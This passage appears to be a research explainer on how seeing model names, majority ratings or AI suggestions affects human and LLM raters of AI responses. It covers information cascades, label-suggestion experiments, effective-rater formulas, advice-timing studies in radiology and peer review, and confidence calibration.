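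The direction of the effect of model names is even harder to predict. In all four studies, the human label had the advantage on average. Model names have no such fixed order, and a new release can change their reputations within months. Raters may also disagree about which name to trust more. Suppose two responses are equally good, half of the raters choose model A 60% of the time because they like its maker, and the other half choose it 40% of the time because they don't. The overall result is 50%, the same as in a blind study, although the name influenced every rater. If the next study recruits more raters who like A's maker, A will appear to have improved.

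## What happens when raters see how others rated the same response?

Unlike a model's name, a majority rating is likely to push most raters in the same direction, because they all see the same rating. In experiments with web documents, online comments and transcribed conversations, people shifted their judgments towards the ones they saw. None of these experiments asked people to rate AI responses, but the tasks were similar.

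### Why follow a majority?

One reason is that a majority rating is evidence. If nine of ten earlier raters called an answer correct, it probably is correct, and a rater who can't check the facts should take that into account.

Copying a verdict also saves effort, since checking a long response may take several minutes. Beck, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating label suggestions for opinion mining in German Covid-19 social media*, showed student annotators labels suggested by a computer model. They discarded the work of one student who had spent less than a second on the average tweet and accepted nearly every suggestion. Popularity can also strengthen other shortcuts. Burghardt, Hogg and Lerman (2018), in *Quantifying the impact of cognitive biases in question answering systems*, found that people favoured answers near the top of a list, and did so more when an answer seemed popular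 or when they had more answers to read.

Finally, annotation projects often check workers by comparing their labels with those of other workers, so anyone who fears losing pay or future work has a reason to enter the majority's score even if they think it is wrong. People may also feel uncomfortable going against a crowd, a motive that *A normative theory of luck* separates from the belief that others know better. The recorded score doesn't show whether a rater changed their mind or only went along with the majority.

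### How sensible raters can all be wrong

Raters can all make the same mistake even if each is careful and honest. Suppose Ana, Ben, Carla and Dev judge, in that order, whether an answer is correct. The answer is equally likely to be right or wrong. Each rater reads it and forms a view that has a 70% chance of being correct. Each also sees the earlier verdicts, but not the reasons for them.

Ana has no verdicts to look at, so she reports her own view, which is that the answer is wrong. Ben thinks so too and votes the same way. (If he had disagreed with Ana, the evidence would have been evenly balanced, and we can assume he would have gone with his own view.)

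Carla thinks the answer is right, but she can work out that Ana and Ben each found it wrong, and their readings are as reliable as hers. Her reading cancels out one of theirs, and the remaining one makes the answer 70% likely to be wrong, so she votes "wrong".

Dev sees three votes to none. He knows that Carla would have voted "wrong" whatever she thought, so her vote gives him no information. That leaves him in the same position as Carla, so he and everyone after him vote "wrong" whatever they think. Economists call this an information cascade.

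After 20 raters, the tally is 20 to 0, but it reflects only Ana's and Ben's opinions. The verdict is therefore about 84% likely to be correct, rather than almost certain as it would be with 20 independent votes.

The first two raters are both right 49% of the time and both wrong 9% of the time. They split the other 42% of the time, and the next rater starts over. About 16% of cascades therefore end in the wrong verdict (9 ÷ 58), and adding raters doesn't reduce that figure. If 25 raters voted blind instead, their majority would be wrong less than 2% of the time.

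Yet copying makes each individual more accurate. Carla and Dev are right 84% of the time on average if they follow a cascade, compared with 70% on their own. Copying is a problem for whoever wants to combine the votes.

Real raters may trust their own reading more than this, which would slow a cascade or break it. Scores also carry more information than yes-or-no verdicts, because someone in Carla's position could give a 3 where the others gave a 2. But early votes are a concern even if raters don't reason perfectly. According to *Self Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes*, earlier studies suggested that the quirks of the first people to choose can influence the choices of those who follow.

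### Invented and true vote counts

Eickhoff (2018), in *Cognitive Biases in Crowdsourcing*, tested how seeing earlier votes affected crowd workers' judgements of whether a document was relevant to a search topic. He compared their answers with expert judgements from NIST, the US standards agency. Workers who saw no votes matched the experts about 80% of the time.

One experiment used 300 pairs of topics and documents, and in half of them the document was relevant to the topic. Workers were told how many of ten earlier users had judged the document relevant, but these numbers were invented. The higher the number, the more often workers called the document relevant, whether or not it was. Low numbers reduced the share of "relevant" verdicts somewhat less strongly than high numbers raised it, and numbers from four to six had little effect.

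Eickhoff then showed workers the true earlier votes, and their accuracy fell from 80% to 76%. His analysis suggests that early mistakes misled later workers. Information cascades alone can't explain this drop, because a rater who weighs the votes sensibly should become more accurate, as Carla and Dev did. The workers probably gave the votes too much weight or read the documents less carefully.

In a larger comparison, with 4,500 pairs and a payment of three cents per label, accuracy was 79% when raters saw no votes and 69% when they saw true votes. The drop was 22 percentage points in one set of news articles but only one point in two of the three medical sets, and it was statistically significant in six of the nine document sets.

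Label errors also affected search system rankings, which closely resemble model leaderboards. Eickhoff ranked past systems using the workers' labels and compared these rankings with ones based on the experts' labels. Across the eight document sets tested, the correlation between the two rankings ranged from 0.74 to 0.93 when workers had seen no votes, and from 0.65 to 0.83 when they had seen votes.

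### A single random vote

A run of high ratings on a website doesn't prove that raters copy each other, because good comments attract high ratings anyway. *Social influence bias* (Muchnik, Aral and Taylor, 2013) solved this problem by randomly giving 101,281 comments on a news-sharing site an up-vote, a down-vote or no vote before other users rated them. The experiment ran for five months.

An artificial up-vote made the next viewer 32% more likely to up-vote the comment, so if ten in 100 viewers would have up-voted it anyway, about 13 would do so after the artificial vote. The effect accumulated, and these comments ended up with ratings 25% higher on average.

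An artificial down-vote had no such lasting effect. It made viewers more likely to vote the comment down, but *The Problem With Online Ratings* (MIT Sloan Management Review) reports that it made them even more likely to vote it up, apparently to correct an undeserved score.

Researchers studying AI responses should not count on such corrections. In MIT News' *How online ratings affect your judgment*, Duncan Watts of Microsoft Research suggested that the asymmetry would be easier to explain if the site's users generally leaned towards positive votes. The herding also varied by subject, appearing for politics, business, and culture and society, but not for economics, IT, fun or general news.

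Another difference is that the site's users could choose whether to vote, while paid raters normally have to judge every response. If the artificial votes had only changed who voted, we could infer little about paid raters from the result. But Taylor (2013), in *Science paper on Social Influence Bias*, writes that the team found little sign of different types of people voting, and that at least part of the effect came from people changing their opinions.

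### Closer estimates and greater confidence

In *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011) measured people's confidence, which votes do not show, as well as their accuracy. The 144 participants in their experiment made estimates over five rounds. Some learned about other people's estimates between rounds, while a control group did not.

People who saw others' estimates converged and became more confident, but their collective error did not shrink. In Nahar and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, source labels had no detectable effect on confidence.

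Lorenz and colleagues also found that the true answer moved towards the edge of the group's range. Suppose the correct answer is 140 and people's first guesses run from 60 to 150. An outsider who saw those guesses would treat 140 as possible. If the guesses then narrowed to between 90 and 110, the outsider would see a firm consensus around 100 and probably rule out 140.

Other researchers dispute how general this harm is. *The power of social influence on estimation accuracy* (2014) cites a study by Rowe, Wright and McColl (2005), in which people became more accurate after receiving statistics or arguments from the rest of their group. In *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022) reanalysed four datasets covering 2,885 people and concluded that the outcome depends partly on how the first estimates are distributed.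 For example, sharing estimates can reduce the error from a few wild guesses, but it is unlikely to fix a mistake that most of the group makes.

### When the earlier verdict comes from a model

Annotation projects increasingly show people a language model's answer and ask them to review it. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) tested this in a preregistered experiment with 410 annotators and over 7,000 annotations.

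The main task used 200 excerpts from community conversations in New York about COVID-19. Annotators chose from 20 labels, such as "Employers" for a speaker who mentioned work as a factor in a health decision. Most annotators saw 20 excerpts, and five people labelled each excerpt. The researchers treated a label as the crowd's choice if at least three of the five picked it.

A control group worked without help. Three other groups saw labels that GPT-4 had chosen. One group saw them in a list headed "Suggested tags", one in a list headed "Suggested tags from AI", and one as highlighting on the answer form. Schroeder and colleagues repeated the test of the plain list with suggestions from another model, Llama 3.1 70B, and with 200 excerpts from conversations in Boston.

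The table gives the share of GPT-4's labels that the New York annotators also chose. The ranges cover the three forms of suggestion.

| Annotators choosing the label | Without suggestions | With suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 of 5 | 40% | 81–87% |
| At least 4 of 5 | 24% | 56–65% |
| All 5 | 8% | 28–38% |

Highlighting the labels on the form produced the highest rate of full agreement. Annotators found the suggestions about equally helpful whether or not the heading mentioned AI.

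The suggestions changed what an analyst would conclude from the conversations. Without them, the crowd applied the label "Basing decisions on data" to four excerpts, making it the rarest of three personal motives for health decisions. With the plain list of suggestions, the count rose to 19, and the label tied for second.

The suggestions also changed the models' measured performance. Schroeder and colleagues used the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of the model's labels that the crowd also chose with the share of the crowd's labels that the model found. GPT-4 averaged 0.47 against the unaided crowd and 0.79 against the crowd that had seen its suggestions. Llama's score rose from 0.44 to 0.79. The models' labels were the same in both comparisons, so the scores rose because the crowd's labels had changed.

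The suggestions did not save time. Unaided annotators spent about 54 seconds on each New York excerpt, while those who saw GPT-4's suggestions spent 66 to 79 seconds. But the assisted groups also had to rate the suggestions, so reading them may not explain the extra time.

In the New York experiment, all the assisted groups reported more confidence in their answers and a better understanding of the task. The paper contradicts itself on whether confidence also rose in the Boston experiment. About 12% of answers to test questions were wrong, with no significant difference between conditions. However, nearly everyone had agreed on the labels for these questions in a trial, so they could not reveal a loss of independent judgement on harder excerpts.

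The higher agreement does not show that the assisted labels were worse. With 20 labels to consider, unaided annotators may overlook some that apply, and a suggestion could remind them. Schroeder and colleagues had no expert answer key, so they could not tell useful reminders from copying. Still, a model's score is hard to trust when the model helped produce the answers used to score it.

A model's suggestion affects raters much as a majority rating does. It gives them an answer that may well be right, and it makes their errors correlated. But raters can see from a six-to-four vote that people found the item difficult, whereas a lone suggestion gives no sign of doubt. Schroeder and colleagues propose showing the model's confidence or alternative labels, which might make raters less likely to copy the suggestion.

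The two kinds of verdict also produce different errors. A cascade depends on which mistakes the first raters make, so it may help the model being rated on one prompt and hurt it on the next. A labeling model that misinterprets a label is likely to misapply it throughout the dataset, and adding more items won't cancel that error. Checking against a second model may not reveal the error, since Llama's labels matched GPT-4's more closely (F1 of 0.62) than either model's labels matched those of the unaided crowd.

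Automated judges also respond to earlier verdicts. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) had eight language models score 20 AI-written texts from 0 to 5. In one condition, the prompt described the text as a revision and gave an attempt number and an earlier score, which the researchers had drawn at random from below the pass mark of 4. Seven of the eight models scored the texts 0.03 to 0.71 points lower on average than they did without this history. It is unclear how much of the drop came from the earlier score itself, because the prompt also called the text a revision and gave an attempt number. In a separate test on 222 business messages that an older system had mislabelled, GPT-4.1 corrected 22% when it saw no earlier label and 11% when it saw the wrong one. An instruction to ignore the history did not reduce the effect on scores in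 a test with one summary, although it did preserve accuracy in another set of messages.

### How many independent raters are left?

According to *Self-serving incentives impair collective decisions by increasing conformity*, individual errors cancel out in an average when people's estimates are independent and spread symmetrically around the right answer. If raters have seen the same verdict, their errors tend to fall in the same direction, so they cancel less.

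A standard formula gives the size of the loss. Let r be the correlation between any two raters' errors on a response, where 0 means the errors are unrelated and 1 means they are identical. Then n raters are worth this many independent ones:

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

The variance of an average rating measures how far it would typically stray from the truth. If each rater's error has variance σ², the average of n independent ratings has variance σ²/n. If the raters share some error, so that any two raters' errors have correlation r, the variance rises to σ²(1 + (n − 1)r)/n. The average of n/(1 + (n − 1)r) independent ratings would have the same variance.

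Ten raters with r = 0.2 are worth 10/2.8, or about 3.6 independent raters. If a researcher treats them as ten, the true margin of error will be about 1.7 times the reported one. Hiring more people soon stops helping:

| Raters | r = 0.05 | r = 0.2 | r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6.9 | 3.6 | 1.8 |
| 100 | 16.8 | 4.8 | 2.0 |
| 1,000 | 19.6 | 5.0 | 2.0 |

If the correlation between any two raters' errors is r, a study's raters can't provide more information than 1/r independent raters, however many it hires. When r = 0.2, that limit is five. Blind raters' errors can also be correlated, for instance when most of them believe a fluent but false answer. Showing raters another rater's verdict adds to this correlation.

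The formula applies to the ratings of one response. A study can still gain from rating more responses if the shared errors differ from one response to the next. Errors from cascades are more likely to differ in this way than errors from a model that makes the same mistake everywhere.

### Why agreement can mislead

Researchers usually treat agreement between raters as a sign that the ratings are reliable. This is reasonable if the raters worked independently, because people who judge at random rarely agree more often than chance predicts. Raters who copied each other or the same source can agree even when their ratings are unreliable.

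Suppose two raters judge answers right or wrong, and each is correct 70% of the time. If their errors are independent, they agree on 58% of answers, because both are correct on 49% and both are mistaken on 9%. If one of them instead copies the other's rating on half of the answers, they agree on 79%, but each is still correct only 70% of the time. Independent raters would each have to be about 88% accurate to agree that often.

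Agreement may therefore rise because raters judge better or because they copy each other, and researchers can't tell which from the agreement figure alone. If they already know which answers are right or wrong, they can check the ratings against those answers to find out. On matters of taste, copying hides differences of opinion.

### When is sharing useful?

Showing raters each other's scores can reveal that one of them has misunderstood the task. Suppose raters are asked to score helpfulness, and one gives every refusal a 1, even when the user asked for help with a crime. The others give well-explained refusals a 5. The first rater's low scores come from misreading the instructions rather than from a different opinion of the responses, so keeping them independent only preserves the mistake. If that rater sees the other scores and asks about the gap, the organiser can explain or rewrite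 the instructions.

The same argument supports sharing ratings during training. New raters can score practice responses, compare their scores with those of experienced raters and discuss the differences. Copying does no damage here because the practice scores need not count towards the results. Discussion also lets raters test the reasons behind a rating, which they can't do if they see only a tally. But new raters could also learn the experienced raters' mistakes.

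Good suggestions can make raters more accurate as well as more consistent with each other. Beck and colleagues asked 21 students to sort German tweets by attitude to the government's Covid-19 measures, and compared the students' labels with experts' labels on 60 of the tweets. Students without suggestions chose the experts' label 71% of the time, while those who saw suggestions from a model trained on the experts' labels chose it 91% of the time. Agreement among the students also rose, from 0.48 to 0.78 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

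But the suggestions were unusually good, matching the experts on 97% of the test tweets. Beck and colleagues had drawn those tweets from the 200 expert-labelled tweets they used to train the model. On tweets held back from training, the model matched the experts only 68% of the time, slightly less often than the unaided students did. The students would therefore have had much less to gain from following the model's suggestions on new tweets.

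## Does it matter whether the information comes before or after the first judgement?

The students who labelled tweets saw each suggestion while they were still deciding. Researchers could instead collect a first answer before showing the suggestion. In a small experiment, radiologists who had to write down their own reading first followed an AI tool less. Other experiments show that information shown after a first answer still changes many scores, and can raise people's confidence more than it improves their answers.

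### One rating at each timing

Suppose Priya is scoring, from 1 to 7, an AI model's answer to a tenant who wants a deposit back. The answer includes the sentence "Landlords usually return the money within a month." Priya could read that as a handy rule of thumb or as a way to avoid saying what the law requires.

If a rater learns beforehand that most others gave the answer a 6, she may look for strengths that would explain that score and skim the rest. She may also start from 6 and lower her score too little, which is anchoring. And she may interpret a vague sentence more generously. A famous model name could affect her attention and interpretation in the same way, but it wouldn't give her a number to start from. Her score alone would not show which of these had happened.

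Suppose Priya reads the answer without any of this, locks in a 4, and then sees the 6. Her original 4 is unaffected, but if the form next asks how confident she is, she may report less confidence than she would have before seeing the 6. If the form lets her revise her score, she may raise it to 5. She may also score the next answer more generously, having learned that other raters are more lenient than she is. Seeing model names after each vote could also help her recognise a model's style later. Only the judgements she makes before her first reveal are certain to be free of its influence.

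### Measuring how far people move

Psychologists study the effect of information that arrives after a first judgement with a set-up called the judge-advisor system. A person (the judge) answers a question, sees someone else's answer (the advice), and then gives a final answer. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) describes a typical version, in which people made a yes-or-no prediction about someone from a profile, saw an AI's prediction and its explanation, and predicted again, reporting their confidence both times.

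When the answers are numbers, researchers can calculate how much of the distance to the advice the person covered:

weight of advice = (final − first) / (advice − first)

If Priya first rates an output 4, sees that most raters gave it 6, and changes her rating to 5, her weight of advice is (5 − 4) / (6 − 4) = 0.5. A weight of 0 would mean she ignored the advice, and 1 would mean she adopted it.

The measure is undefined when the advice equals the first answer, and it can become very large when the two are close. Someone who estimates 50, sees 51 and settles on 53 gets a weight of 3. An average can also hide what individuals did, since a mean of 0.5 could come from everyone moving halfway to the advice, or from half of them copying it and the other half ignoring it. Because the formula needs a first answer, it can't measure the influence of information shown before that answer.

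The weight Priya should give the 6 depends on where it came from, so moving halfway towards it could be too far or not far enough. If it came from one other rater who is as reliable as she is and whose errors are unrelated to hers, the best estimate is the midpoint, a weight of 0.5. If it is the average of nine such raters, she is one of ten, so the 6 should get a weight of 0.9, for a score of 5.8. If the nine copied each other so much that they were worth only two independent raters, the best weight is two-thirds, for a score of about 5.3.

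That calculation applies to a rater who wants her own answer to be as accurate as possible. An organiser who plans to average all ten scores would prefer that she give the other nine opinions zero weight, because a revised score counts them a second time.

People often trust their own opinion too much and heavily discount advice that is far from it, according to the research that *Does More Advice Help?* (2024) reviews. Still, the weights in some recent experiments are not small. In *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026), people made forecasts and then saw a recommendation. The average weight of advice was 0.41 for a personal AI and 0.44 for a human expert, after the researchers left out cases where the advice was within five units of the first forecast and limited the ratios to between 0 and 1. Fitting one weight to all the forecasts together gave 0.55 for both advisers, so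 the choice of method affected the result more than the choice of adviser did.

Experts also shift their judgements toward AI output. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) reports that pathology experts who used an AI tool gave its output an average weight of 0.51, and that the output influenced them more under time pressure. Paid raters often work quickly, so the time-pressure result may apply to them.

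Moving towards advice often makes people more accurate. In *Do Humans Trust Advice More if it Comes from AI?* (2021), answers improved after advice in all four datasets, whether the adviser was an AI or a person. But advice can also stop people from admitting they are unsure. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) found that people chose "I don't know" 35% of the time without AI advice and 1% of the time with it. When correct answers earned money, the figures were 39% and 7%. The advice in these experiments could be wrong, and in one comparison without money at stake, people got 27% of answers right on their own and only 7% with the AI's help. If a rating form offers a "can't tell" option, raters might mostly stop choosing it once they see someone else's verdict.

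### The same advice at two different times

None of those results shows what difference the order makes, because that requires comparing a group that sees the advice at the start with a group that sees the same advice after answering. Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, made this comparison with 19 veterinary radiologists at a pet healthcare company. Each radiologist examined 40 X-rays of dogs and decided which of 33 possible findings were present in each.

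An AI tool estimated the chance of each finding and put a red triangle next to any it rated at 60% or more. Eleven radiologists saw the tool's output together with the X-ray. The other eight entered a provisional reading, clicked a button to see the output, and could then change their answers.

| | Saw AI output at once | Gave own reading first |
|---|---|---|
| Marked a finding that the AI had flagged | 71% | 65% |
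| The same, for findings that need urgent care | 67% | 65% |
| The same, for other findings | 76% | 65% |
| Overall accuracy | 91% | 90% |

The gap of six percentage points in the first row is suggestive but not conclusive (one-sided p = 0.07). A sharper test compares findings just below and just above the tool's cut-off. A finding rated 59% should look much like one rated 61%, but only the second gets a triangle. If radiologists mark the second kind far more often, the triangle is probably the reason. At the cut-off, the share of findings that radiologists marked jumped by 24 percentage points in the group that saw the output at once and by 11 points in the group that answered first. The difference between the groups was statistically significant (p < 0.01).

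Even the 11 points probably overstate the effect of late triangles. After seeing the output, the second group added only 47 flagged findings, about 4% of the cases where a triangle appeared. In total they changed 70 of their 10,560 answers, 65 of them towards the tool's answer. The 70 changes are equal to 5% of the answers on which they had disagreed with the tool.

Five per cent is far less than the weights of 0.4 to 0.5 in the forecasting and pathology studies. One difference is that a forecaster can move partway towards the advice, whereas a radiologist giving a yes-or-no answer has to reverse the diagnosis. Fogliato and colleagues suggest that reopening a finished case also takes effort. The radiologists who answered first said that the tool had helped with 17% of the images, compared with 36% in the other group, but with so few people this gap could be due to chance.

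The tool was 94% accurate, which was better than the radiologists, so ignoring it did not help them. The group that saw its output from the start did slightly better where the tool was right and worse where it was wrong. On findings where radiologists usually agree, this group was 62% accurate when the tool was wrong, compared with 66% for the group that answered first. A clinic might accept a few copied errors in exchange for the tool's help, but a study that needs independent ratings could not.

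The experiment was small, and five of the 24 radiologists originally selected for it did not finish. Fogliato and colleagues summarise earlier comparisons with lay people, which gave mixed results. Green and Chen (2019) found a marginal gain in performance when people had to predict first. Buçinca and colleagues (2021) found that answering first made people less likely to follow wrong advice. Fogliato and different colleagues (2021) detected no effect of the order.

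Nobody appears to have randomly assigned raters of AI responses to learn the model's identity or the majority rating either before or after they judge. The radiologists' task resembles rating in that both involve judging material on which experts disagree. But radiologists have professional training and a reputation to protect, and a rater who has spent two minutes on a chatbot's answer may be much more willing than a radiologist to change a score.

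### Reviewers who see other scores after giving their own

Scientific reviewing is a closer match to rating in which the rater can revise a score. For *Social Influence among Experts*, Teplitskiy, Ranu and colleagues ran an experiment during a real competition for research proposals. Medical school faculty first scored proposals independently. They then saw scores that the researchers had invented but attributed to other anonymous reviewers, and they could revise their own. A control group followed the same steps without seeing any scores from others.

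The 247 reviewers who saw invented scores changed their own 47% of the time, even though they were experts and had already committed to a score. Reviewers with very high citation counts changed their scores 24% less often than others, and women changed theirs 13% more often than men. Letting people revise can therefore change how much each rater influences the result. If some raters hold firm and others move towards the group, the final average leans towards those who held firm.

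Reviewers who had given a very good score lowered it 64% of the time after seeing worse invented scores, but those who had given a very bad score raised it only 24% of the time after seeing better ones. Someone who cares only about accuracy should give another opinion the same weight whether it is more or less favourable than their own, because that weight depends on how reliable each opinion is.

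Lane, Teplitskiy and colleagues (2021), in *Conservatism Gets Funded?*, found the same asymmetry in two competitions. The first seems to be the one just described, since it also had 277 reviewers and 47 proposals. The second was new and offered awards of up to $50,000. In both, reviewers who saw scores lower than their own lowered theirs by more points than reviewers who saw higher scores raised theirs. Reviewers in the second competition also explained their changes. Those who had seen lower scores tended to write about further weaknesses in the proposal, so they may have gone back to look for them.

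Scientists may be more likely than raters of chatbot answers to see criticism as a sign of expertise. Muchnik and colleagues found the opposite asymmetry on a news-sharing site, where artificial up-votes had a lasting effect but users corrected the down-votes. A majority rating shown after the first judgement may therefore lower AI scores in some settings and raise them in others.

Outside experiments, reviewers revise their scores less than 47% of the time. Liu, Jecmen and colleagues (2023), in *Testing for Reviewer Anchoring in Peer Review*, cite figures from two computer science conferences where reviewers could change their scores after reading the authors' replies. Scores changed in 9.8% of reviews at one and 13% at the other. Busy reviewers may never return to the paper, whereas Teplitskiy and colleagues showed participants the other scores and invited them to revise their own. A low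 revision rate in a rating study may therefore mean only that raters did not look again.

Liu, Jecmen and colleagues tested whether people's first scores keep them from fully revising their judgement later. They had 108 researchers each review a fake paper whose main result appeared in an animated chart. The control group saw the working animation, which showed an improvement of 0.40 points on a five-point scale. The other group saw a frozen frame that showed an improvement of only 0.02. After these reviewers had submitted their scores, the experimenters told them that a technical error had frozen the chart, showed them the animation and let them revise. If these reviewers had anchored on their first scores, their revised scores should have stayed below those of the control group.

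The experiment did not detect reviewers staying anchored to their first ratings. Before the correction, a randomly chosen control reviewer had a 64% chance of rating the paper's evaluation section higher than a randomly chosen reviewer from the frozen-chart group, with ties split evenly. After the correction, the chance was 49%. However, with about 54 people in each group, the margin of error would be roughly ±11 percentage points, so the experiment could easily have missed an anchoring effect half the size of the original gap.

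The reviewers in this study had learned a new fact about the paper that clearly made their old score out of date, while the radiologists had learned only that a machine disagreed with them. People may revise freely when they find that they misread something, but still resist when they find that they are in a minority. Showing raters the majority rating after their first judgement is closer to the radiologists' case, unless the rating comes with a reason, such as a factual error that the rater had overlooked.

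Committing to a view first may also limit the influence of whoever speaks first in a discussion. Stelmakh, Rastogi and colleagues (2020) tested this influence at a large machine learning conference in *A Large Scale Randomized Controlled Trial on Herding in Peer-Review Discussions*, using borderline papers whose reviewers had already submitted different scores. For half of the papers, the organisers asked the most positive reviewer to open the discussion and the most negative one to respond, and they reversed the order for the rest. If reviewers followed the first speaker, the conference should have accepted more papers from the first group. Liu, Jecmen and colleagues report that the trial found no evidence of this. But participants in both groups could read each other's reviews, so the trial tested the effect of speaking order, not the effect of seeing other opinions.

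Knowing about an earlier verdict can bias reviewers against a paper before they read it. *Prior and Prejudice* (2020) describes a randomised experiment in which novice reviewers were biased against papers they believed were resubmissions, which suggests that other reviewers had already rejected them. These reviewers gave no blind score first, whereas Teplitskiy and colleagues' reviewers each did, and the funders based the awards on those blind scores alone.

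Closer agreement after a reveal is weak evidence of better judgement. *Insights from the ICLR Peer Review and Rebuttal Process* (2025) documents how reviewers' scores converged at another conference, but without a control group it cannot attribute the convergence to their reading each other's reviews. In an older study by Hofer and colleagues (2000), described by Stelmakh and colleagues, pairs of reviewers discussed the quality of medical care. Afterwards, agreement rose within pairs but not between them. If discussion had led each pair to the right answer, agreement between pairs should have risen too. Boudreau takes a similar view of the wider literature in *Field Experiments in the Science of Science*, concluding that changes to the review process alter what reviewers do more clearly than they improve their judgement.

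### Confidence can rise faster than accuracy

Confidence is how sure raters say they are, and calibration is how well that matches how often they are right. A rater who is 70% sure of each answer and gets 70% of them right is perfectly calibrated. One who is 85% sure and gets 70% right is overconfident by 15 points. (Persuasion researchers use a narrower term, thought confidence, for how sure people are of their own thoughts about a message.)

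*Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2025) measured people's answers and their confidence before and after they saw a model's answer. Participants recruited through Prolific each answered ten yes-or-no questions that called for some reasoning about facts, and stated the probability that they were right. They could then change both the answer and the probability. One group got no new information before doing so. A second saw the answer of GPT-4o, o1 or Llama 3.1, and a third saw the model's answer and its stated confidence.

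The researchers paid participants in a way that rewarded them for reporting their confidence honestly. A computer drew a random number between 0 and 100%. If the number was below the participant's stated confidence, the participant won a bonus for a correct answer. Otherwise, they won the bonus with a chance equal to the number. Someone who believed they were 60% likely to be right but claimed 90% would lose out if the computer drew 80%, because they would be relying on an answer they thought was 60% likely to be right instead of getting an 80% chance of the bonus.

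| Shown after the first answer | Correct, first → final | Average confidence, first → final |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 64.8% → 65.2% | 68.1% → 69.2% |
| Model's answer | 63.0% → 69.0% | 66.7% → 77.7% |
| Model's answer and its confidence | 62.4% → 69.9% | 68.5% → 84.5% |

A second look without new information changed very little, so the model's answers must account for most of the change in the other groups. The answers raised people's accuracy by about six or seven percentage points, but confidence rose by 11 points in the second group and 16 in the third. Overconfidence, the gap between average confidence and accuracy, therefore grew from 3.7 to 8.7 points in the second group and from 6.1 to 14.6 in the third.

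Greater confidence would have been harmless if it had kept pace with accuracy. If the second group had ended up 73% sure instead of 78%, its calibration would have been about as good as before. The models' overstated confidence was part of the problem. On these questions, GPT-4o was right 68% of the time, but its stated confidence was 94%, and the other two models were also overconfident. Showing people the models' stated confidence raised their own confidence further without significantly improving their accuracy.

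People who were unsure at first were affected most. Compared with the control group, seeing the model's answer raised their accuracy by 8.6 points and their overconfidence by 7.0 points. When they also saw the model's confidence, the increases were 11.9 and 14.1 points. People who were already sure of an answer changed little. When the model's stated confidence was below 90%, seeing its answer brought no detectable gain in accuracy but raised overconfidence by at least 13 points.

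The sample of 1,161 leaves out about 200 people who finished the experiment, and the paper gives two opposite versions of its exclusion rule. The averages fit the version that removed people who often reported less than 50% confidence. That version makes sense for a yes-or-no question, because anyone below 50% should have picked the other answer. The experiment also had no group that saw the model's answer first, so it can compare late information only with no information, not with early information.

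It does provide slight evidence that a reveal affects later items. People who saw both the answer and the confidence gave their first answers to each question faster than the other groups did. This difference was absent in the first round and developed as the experiment went on. They may have put less work into their first answers once they had learned that help was coming. Across all ten rounds, their first answers were right 62.4% of the time, against 64.8% in the control group. That gap is consistent with less effort but too small to prove it.

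A rating of taste has no correct answer, so researchers can't measure its calibration this way. They could still ask raters to predict something checkable, such as whether most blind raters would prefer the same response, and compare the predictions with the blind raters' choices.

### Weighting scores by confidence

The majority rating can influence the result even if raters see it only after their scores are locked. This can happen if raters report their confidence after seeing the majority rating and the analysis gives confident raters more weight.

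Take three raters who give a response 3, 5 and 5. With equal weights, the average is 13/3, or 4.33. They then learn that most people gave it a 5. The rater who gave a 3 now reports a confidence of 0.3, and the other two report 0.9. The weighted average is:

(0.3 × 3 + 0.9 × 5 + 0.9 × 5) / (0.3 + 0.9 + 0.9) = 9.9 / 2.1 = 4.71

The result has gone up by 0.38 points, although no score has changed, because the dissenter's share of the total weight has fallen from a third to a seventh. If the organiser discarded every rating with a confidence below 0.5, the dissenter's 3 would be dropped and the average would be 5. But the dissenter might be the only one of the three who had noticed a false claim in the response.

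The confidence figures in this example are invented, but there is some evidence that agreement and disagreement affect confidence in this way. Fogliato and colleagues used radiologists' wish for a colleague's opinion as a rough measure of doubt. When radiologists marked a finding that the AI had not flagged, those who had seen its output from the start wanted a second opinion 11% of the time, against 6% for those who had answered first. When the radiologist and the AI both marked a finding, the figures were 1% for those who had seen the output from the start and 3% for those who had answered first. The numbers are noisy, but they suggest that seeing the output first made radiologists less sure when they disagreed with it and surer when they agreed. In Lane and colleagues' second competition, reviewers who had seen scores equal to or higher than their own were more likely to mention confidence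 in their first judgement. Lorenz and colleagues' participants also grew more confident after seeing other people's estimates.

Weighting votes by confidence is reasonable in itself. Sun, Li and colleagues ran a separate test in which people answered similar questions without help from a model. People were right 81% of the time when they called their answer certain and 54% of the time when they called it a coin toss. When raters judge independently, the standard formula for combining yes-or-no votes gives each vote a weight of ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the chance that the vote is right and ln is the natural logarithm. That gives 1.45 for the certain answers and 0.16 for the coin tosses, so a certain answer should count about nine times as much.

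That calculation assumes that each rater's confidence reflects their own reading. Once raters have seen the majority rating, high confidence may mean only that they learned they agreed with it, and weighting by that confidence then counts the majority's opinion twice. If the three raters had each reported a confidence of 0.6 before seeing the majority rating, the weighted average would have stayed at 4.33.

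## What did persuasion studies find about learning the source before or after a message?

In that example, the majority rating changed the average by changing how sure three people felt, while their scores stayed the same. In laboratory studies of a related effect, persuasion researchers found that people who learn a message's source after reading it may keep their original thoughts but become more or less sure of them. If those thoughts were critical, a trusted source can make the message less persuasive.

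### The standard experiment

Persuasion researchers measure attitudes, meaning how favourably a person views what a message recommends. They start with two messages that recommend the same thing, one with strong arguments and one with weak ones. Ohio State University's *People reject popular opinions if they already hold opposing views, study finds* (2010) describes an experiment in which students in Spain received arguments for an unfamiliar company where they might do an internship. One strong argument was that flexible schedules kept the company's workers satisfied, and one weak argument was that the company had an attractive logo.

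The weak message is easy to criticise, so most of people's thoughts about it are objections, even though it doesn't argue against the company and the researchers don't have to ask for objections. The strong message mostly produces favourable thoughts.

Participants then list the thoughts they had, and the researchers work out whether each person's list leans for or against the proposal. Either before or after the message, the researchers also tell a random half of participants that it came from a source with high credibility, such as an expert, and tell the rest that it came from one with low credibility. Finally, participants rate their confidence in the thoughts they listed and then how favourable they are to the proposal.

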